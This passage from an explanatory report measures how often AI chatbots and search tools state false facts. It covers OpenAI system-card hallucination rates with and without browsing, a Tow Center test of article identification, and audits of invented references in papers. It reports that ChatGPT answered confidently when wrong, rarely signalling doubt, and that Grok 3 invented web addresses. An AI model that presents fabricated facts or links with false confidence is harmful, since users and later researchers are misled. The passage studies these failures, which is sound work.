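| Responses with at least one major error | 4.8% | 22.0% | 11.6% | 20.6% |
| Correct claims per response | 7.2 | 7.7 | 5.9 | 6.8 |

By these figures, o3 made about 1.1 wrong claims per response, and gpt-5-thinking made about one per three responses. gpt-5-thinking made nearly as many correct claims as o3, so it didn't make fewer wrong claims by saying much less.

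The absolute rates are less certain than the ranking. When people independently judged claims the grader had extracted, they agreed with it 75% of the time. After reviewing the disagreements, OpenAI concluded that the grader tended to find more real errors than the people did. That is plausible, but a rate of 4.5% can't be very precise when the grader and the people disagreed on a quarter of the claims.

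The check also can't isolate the effect of browsing, because all four models could browse and OpenAI didn't run the same prompts with browsing off. The card doesn't give the share of answers that involved a search, either. gpt-5-thinking could have made fewer errors than o3 because it searched better, remembered more, reasoned more carefully or left out details it was unsure of. People also ask ChatGPT for help with many things besides rare facts, so error rates on obscure subjects may be much higher than the average.

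The card's smaller test on public prompts is more useful for that question. The table gives the share of wrong claims without and with browsing, taken from OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* and *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*.

| Subject of the prompts | gpt-5-thinking | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Broad concepts | 1.1% → 0.7% | 5.9% → 4.5% |
| Specific objects, such as people and places | 1.4% → 0.8% | 7.9% → 5.1% |
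| Biographies | 3.7% → 1.0% | 24.2% → 5.7% |

Browsing removed about three-quarters of the errors in biographies for both models, but only a quarter to a third of the errors about broad concepts. Without browsing, both models did worst on biographies, which are full of dates, places and job titles that few documents mention. As in the other paired tests, search helped most where memory was weakest. However, o3 graded the answers, including its own, and the totals don't show how many correct claims became wrong with browsing.

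### Later system cards

OpenAI repeated the production check in December 2025. According to its *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), GPT-5.2 Thinking did about as well as its predecessors or slightly better. With browsing on, fewer than 1% of its claims were wrong in each of five areas, including law, finance and current events.

The December figures can't be compared directly with the August ones. Aigazine, citing the newer card, reports that GPT-5 Thinking got 1.1% of claims wrong and made a major error in 7.3% of responses. In August the figures for gpt-5-thinking were 4.5% and 4.8%. The share of wrong claims fell by about three-quarters, while the share of responses with a major error rose by about half. OpenAI must have changed something, such as the prompts, the grader or the way it counts claims.

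The December card may also contain the comparison that the August one lacked. *GPT‑5.2* (stephenvantran, 2025), a blog post citing the news site Mashable, gives hallucination rates of 16.8% for GPT-5 Thinking, 12.7% for GPT-5.1 Thinking and 10.9% for GPT-5.2 Thinking, with a lower rate for GPT-5.2 when it could browse. Aigazine's figures for responses with a major error are 7.3%, 8.8% and 5.8%. The two sets of figures are probably the same measure with browsing off and on, though neither source makes this clear. If so, browsing cut the share of faulty responses by 31% to 57%, depending on the model.

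OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports factual accuracy on harder prompts than before, from conversations that users had flagged for errors. GPT-5.5's claims were "23% more likely to be factually correct" than those of GPT-5.4, but its responses were only 3% less likely to contain an error, because it made more claims per response. Taken literally, the 23% figure is possible only if at most 81% of GPT-5.4's claims were correct, so OpenAI may have meant that GPT-5.5's claims were 23% less likely to be wrong.

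OpenAI tested the August 2026 update of GPT-5.6 on three sets of prompts: conversations heavy in factual claims, conversations that users had flagged, and difficult medical, legal and financial questions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol made roughly 60% fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 Instant on all three. OpenAI warns that these results don't reflect how often errors occur in ordinary use. The change to these prompts makes sense for developers, since a test on which models are wrong 1% of the time can barely show improvement. But it also means that these two cards provide no updated estimate of how often ChatGPT misinforms its users.

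### Finding an article from an excerpt

Some product tests come closer to identifier mapping. For *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published in Columbia Journalism Review in March 2025, researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism gave eight AI search tools excerpts from news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. They tested every tool on ten articles from each of 20 publishers, for a total of 1,600 queries, and checked by hand whether the article, publisher and address were right.

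The tools gave incorrect answers to more than 60% of the queries. Error rates ranged from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of its 200 articles, signalled doubt in only 15 responses and never declined to answer. Microsoft's Copilot declined more questions than it answered.

An excerpt is a good search key because its exact wording usually appears in only one article and its copies. The researchers chose only excerpts for which Google returned the original article among its first three results, so the failures can't be blamed on a lack of information on the web. But because they excluded every excerpt on which Google failed, the test doesn't show how much better Google is. A person using Google would also have to pick the right article from three results, while the AI tools had to give just one.

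Search tools that identified the right article didn't always link to it. Grok 3 often invented the address even when it had identified the article, and 154 of its 200 citations led to error pages. Other tools linked to copies. Perplexity Pro cited syndicated versions of three of the ten Texas Tribune articles, although Perplexity had a partnership with the Tribune. A copy has the right text but isn't the record the user asked for, much like the ISBN of the wrong edition.

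Blocked access explains some, but not most, of the failures. Publishers can ask a company not to crawl their sites, and several had done so. Although ten of the 20 publishers allowed Gemini's crawler, Gemini gave only one completely correct answer. Perplexity Pro identified nearly a third of the 90 excerpts from publishers that had blocked it, perhaps by finding the text elsewhere.

The researchers ran each query once, although the same prompt can produce different answers. They also could not see whether a tool had searched, what it had searched for or what came back, so an invented address could mean that the model never found the article or that it found the article but failed to copy the link. Their earlier study of ChatGPT alone had found similar problems in November 2024.

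The products the Tow Center tested are now old. Rao and colleagues' more recent measurement of invented web addresses suggests that broken links have become much less common, but it covered different products and a different task.

### Invented references in published papers

Errors that users don't catch can end up in papers. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. The papers came from arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, which host papers before peer review, and PubMed Central, which holds published biomedical articles. They estimate that papers in these collections contained 146,932 invented references in 2025.

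They first looked up each reference's title in two large indexes of scholarly work and found matches for 95.1% of the references. A language model then removed references to things other than academic papers and corrected badly extracted titles, which left 1.54% unmatched. They searched Google Scholar for those.

A real reference can go unmatched if it is to an obscure report or the software misreads it. Zhao and colleagues therefore didn't classify individual references. They treated the share that went unmatched before language models came into wide use as the method's normal error, and attributed the increase since then to invented references. By August 2025 this increase had reached 0.21% of references in bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% in arXiv and 1.91% in SSRN, which covers the social sciences, law and the humanities.

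Smaller audits show why such a baseline is needed. The first version of *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* put the share of fabricated references in AI survey papers at 17%. The figure fell to 0.14% when the researcher worked from the papers' source files, because errors in extracting and classifying references had produced nearly all of the first result. In *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of research on computing education, manual checking confirmed only 30 of 464 suspicious references as fabricated.

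Subtracting a baseline works only if the method's normal error stays the same over time. If authors now cite more blog posts, software pages or very new papers that the indexes lack, the unmatched share would rise even if no references were invented. Papers whose abstracts showed stronger signs of AI-assisted writing had more unmatched references, both across fields and between papers, which is some evidence against this explanation. But fields that use AI heavily, such as computer science, may also cite more unindexed material, so the link isn't conclusive.

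The total also involves two extrapolations. Zhao and colleagues had data up to August 2025 and assumed that the trend continued to the end of the year. For PubMed Central they used a 10% sample, and they appear to have scaled it up to get their monthly estimate of 8,140 invented references there, which is nearly two-thirds of the August total for all four collections.

A study in *The Lancet* by Topaz and colleagues found far fewer fabricated references. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) reports that they checked 97.1 million references in biomedical papers and identified 4,046 fabricated ones in 2,810 papers. In 2025, one paper in 458 contained a fabricated reference. With about 1.4 fabricated references per affected paper and 39 checked references per paper, roughly 0.008% of references were fabricated, about one-thirtieth of Zhao and colleagues' figure for PubMed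 Central.

Different methods could account for much of this gap. Topaz and colleagues checked only references that had a DOI or a PubMed ID, and an invented paper may often have neither. Zhao and colleagues needed only a title, but their excess may include some real works. The true rate probably lies between the two.

The studies agree much more closely on the trend, which is upward. Topaz and colleagues found a fabricated reference in 1 of every 2,828 papers in 2023 and 1 of every 277 in early 2026. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) found that the share of papers with fabricated references at computational linguistics conferences rose from 0.28% in 2024 to 2.59% in 2025. *Testing Our Foundations* found 3 fabricated references in the 2025 proceedings of the largest computing education conference and 17 in the 2026 proceedings.

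### Whether the writers' tools had searched

The audit shows that published papers contain invented references, but not how the authors' tools produced them. A chatbot could have written a reference from memory, or searched the web and made up the details it couldn't find. Authors rarely disclose which tool they used, let alone whether its search was on.

The steepest rise began in mid-2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT's release. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this delay may reflect the arrival of AI search and research assistants. But a later rise could also come from more people using chatbots for references, or from authors checking those references less carefully.

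The rate of invented references in papers can't exceed the rate at which tools invent them. In experiments between 2023 and 2025 that Zhao and colleagues cite, models invented 19.9% to 91.4% of the references they supplied. At those rates, unchecked references from such tools would need to make up only 0.4% to 2% of all references to produce the excess in arXiv. The three search-enabled models that Liu and colleagues tested in July 2026 invented about 0.3%. Even if every reference in arXiv had come from tools that reliable and nobody had checked them, the rate would be below the observed 0.39%.

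Most of the invented references in 2025 papers must therefore have come from tools much less reliable than the best search-enabled models of 2026. These tools could have been weaker search products or models answering from memory, and the audit can't distinguish between the two.

Zhao and colleagues looked only for titles that don't exist, so their check misses real titles with the wrong DOI, volume or year. These errors matter most for identifiers, and they were common in Rao and Callison-Burch's test of BibTeX entries written with web search.

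Existing checks catch few invented references. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of those submitted to arXiv get past its moderators. Among bioRxiv preprints that later appeared in journals, 85.3% of the invented references remained in the published version. Papers in which at least half the references were unmatched became only slightly more common, while papers with a few unmatched references increased much faster, so an editor can't find the problem by looking for obviously bad reference lists.

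Invented references can mislead later searches. Google Scholar creates entries for works that it finds only in other papers' reference lists, and Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of such entries that match no real publication. A person or chatbot that looks up an invented title may find one and take it as confirmation that the work exists. The audit has a similar weakness. It accepts a title that several papers cite in the same form, so its count misses invented references that other authors have copied.
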